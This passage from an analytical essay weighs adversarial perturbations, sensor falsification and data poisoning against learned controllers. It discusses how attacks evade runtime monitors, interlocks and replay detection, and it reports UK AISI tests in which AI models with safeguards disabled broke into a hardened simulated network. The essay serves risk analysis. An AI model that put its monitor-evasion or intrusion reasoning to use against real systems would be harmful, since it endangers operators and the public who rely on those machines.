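Gleave and his colleagues trained simulated players to beat other trained players at games such as football and sumo wrestling. One goalkeeper won by dropping to the ground and wiggling its legs, after which the striker stamped about and fell over. The attackers needed less than 3 per cent of the training time their victims had needed. The victims played far better when they could not see their opponents, which suggests that the odd behaviour itself made their policies fail. An attacker could try this on a self-driving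 car by behaving oddly in front of it, without breaking into its systems.

Later writers still disagree about computed perturbations. *Position* (2025), a paper about proofs of robustness, calls them a "clear and present danger" that will grow as companies put models into systems that people have reason to manipulate. That is partly a forecast, so a lack of past incidents can't refute it.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade a program that looks for intruders on computer networks. It gives three reasons why attackers wouldn't: they cannot see inside the model, they cannot send it test inputs, and they have little freedom to change network data while keeping it realistic. A breach that let the intruder copy the model would remove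 the first two obstacles but not the third.

Attackers can also find perturbations without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best and repeats. Purely random changes even made several of Fan and colleagues' simulated robots unsafe, though such changes affect systems that use cameras far less.

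### Reasons to falsify data anyway

An intruder may have access only to the sensor link. The Chinese tax fraudsters seem to have been in this position, since they controlled the picture but still needed the system to let them in. Such an intruder has a good reason to falsify sensor data, but not to make only small changes. Suppose a car enters a bend with a radius of 200 metres at 20 metres a second, and the intruder replaces its camera images with a recording of a straight road. The car goes straight on and, if its wheel starts 80 centimetres from the line, crosses it after about 0.9 seconds. The intruder doesn't need a copy of the policy to do this.

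A second possible reason to deceive the learned controller is that an interlock blocks the intruder's own commands. An interlock is a device or program that refuses certain commands, such as a command to open a valve when the pressure is too high. It will normally refuse the same command from a deceived controller, so the perturbation helps only if the machine checks who sent each command and the intruder therefore needs the real controller to send it.

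False readings can deceive the interlock as well as a runtime monitor. An intruder could then combine the false readings with a direct command, which is again a reason to falsify data rather than fool the policy. Triton's makers attacked the safety system directly.

Stealth seems a better argument for small changes. In ud din and Ahmed's simulation, monitors raised far fewer alarms during the carefully fitted attack than during cruder ones. A deceived policy also leaves misleading evidence. In the car's log, the command to steer off the road comes from the car's own controller, whereas an injected steering command matches none of the policy's outputs. This would suit a saboteur who wants a crash to look like an accident, but it would be of little use to an extortionist, who wants the victim to know about the attack.

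Stuxnet hid its damage by replaying old sensor readings, so an attack can be stealthy without being small. But replay is risky for the attacker when the machine's actions affect its sensor readings. If a car turns its wheels and the road in the replayed video doesn't shift to match, a monitor that compares the two can raise an alarm. A small change to the live video avoids this problem because the rest of the image still responds to the steering.

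Poisoned data can outlast the break-in, which is probably the strongest answer to the objection. An injected command works only while the intruder, or a program the intruder left behind, can still send it, so command access is no substitute for poisoning. However, the change to the data may have to be large. Microsoft took Tay, the only poisoned learner among Tuovinen and Halunen's six cases, offline within a day because its behaviour was so obviously wrong.

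The objection is therefore strongest when an intruder who makes small changes to live sensor data can also send commands. It is much weaker when the intruder wants to cause a hidden fault or can reach only the training data.

### How cheap a break-in has become

All of these attacks require the intruder to break in first. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether AI models can break into simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on its hardest range so far, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research.

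AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy cyber range (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had planted a weak path for the models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. The range's protections included signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. It had to recover the scrambled password of the research division's main administrator account, which would give it control of that division's Windows computers.

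| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Without help, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

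Twelve successes in a row do not prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still produce such a run about one time in twenty. But even 78 per cent would be a very high success rate against a network that follows so much standard security advice.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms. AISI had switched off one of Windows' defences against password theft because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models pose as computers inside the network, so they could skip breaking into its outer machines. The simulated network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

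Active defenders would probably stop many attempts, but the low cost lets an attacker try often. If defenders stopped 95 per cent of attempts, an attacker paying $168 per attempt would spend an average of $3,360 per success. This assumes attempts are independent, but each failure would warn the defenders, so later attempts might be less likely to succeed.

Other tests had more mixed results. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard and none of those rated elite, the top category. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on an AISI range that imitates an industrial control system, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That range is more like the machines in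 this field than an office network is.

AISI also turned off the safeguards meant to stop these models from helping with attacks. Attackers can't do that with a closed model, but they can modify an open-weight model, whose weights are public. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models were about seven months behind the best closed ones on an easier AISI range. One long attempt with the cheapest open model cost $1.19. If the delay stays the same, an open model might solve Zero Energy by about mid-2027. However, AISI cautions that earlier gaps don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

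Attackers outside the laboratory have begun to use such tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said none of the weaknesses these attackers used were new. AI models that reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026 also mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Both findings fit Sanabria's rule.

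### What cheaper break-ins mean for learned controllers

Zero Energy is most relevant to attacks on a company's stored files. A firm that trains controllers probably keeps its recorded data, training settings and model weights on a somewhat similar network. An intruder with administrator rights there could poison the data, lower a learning rate or copy a policy to study it. Altering a moving car's camera images in real time would take further steps, because the car is a separate machine with its own connections and protections.

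The test ended once the model had the administrator's password. It involved no learned controller, so it provides no evidence about whether a model could find a harmful perturbation or whether an intruder would try to. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but will not fundamentally change their goals.

Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of a break-in each year, and one intruder in a hundred would try to make its controller unsafe with a perturbation. The yearly chance of such an attempt is then 0.1 per cent. If cheap AI raises the chance of a break-in to 50 per cent, the chance of an attempt rises to 0.5 per cent, even though the proportion of intruders who would try it stays the same.

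The share of intruders who try could also change. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack. A model that can build its own hacking tools might also compute a perturbation with little human effort, which would weaken the objection that perturbations are too much work. But the same model would also make it easier to send harmful commands directly, so an intruder might still do that instead.
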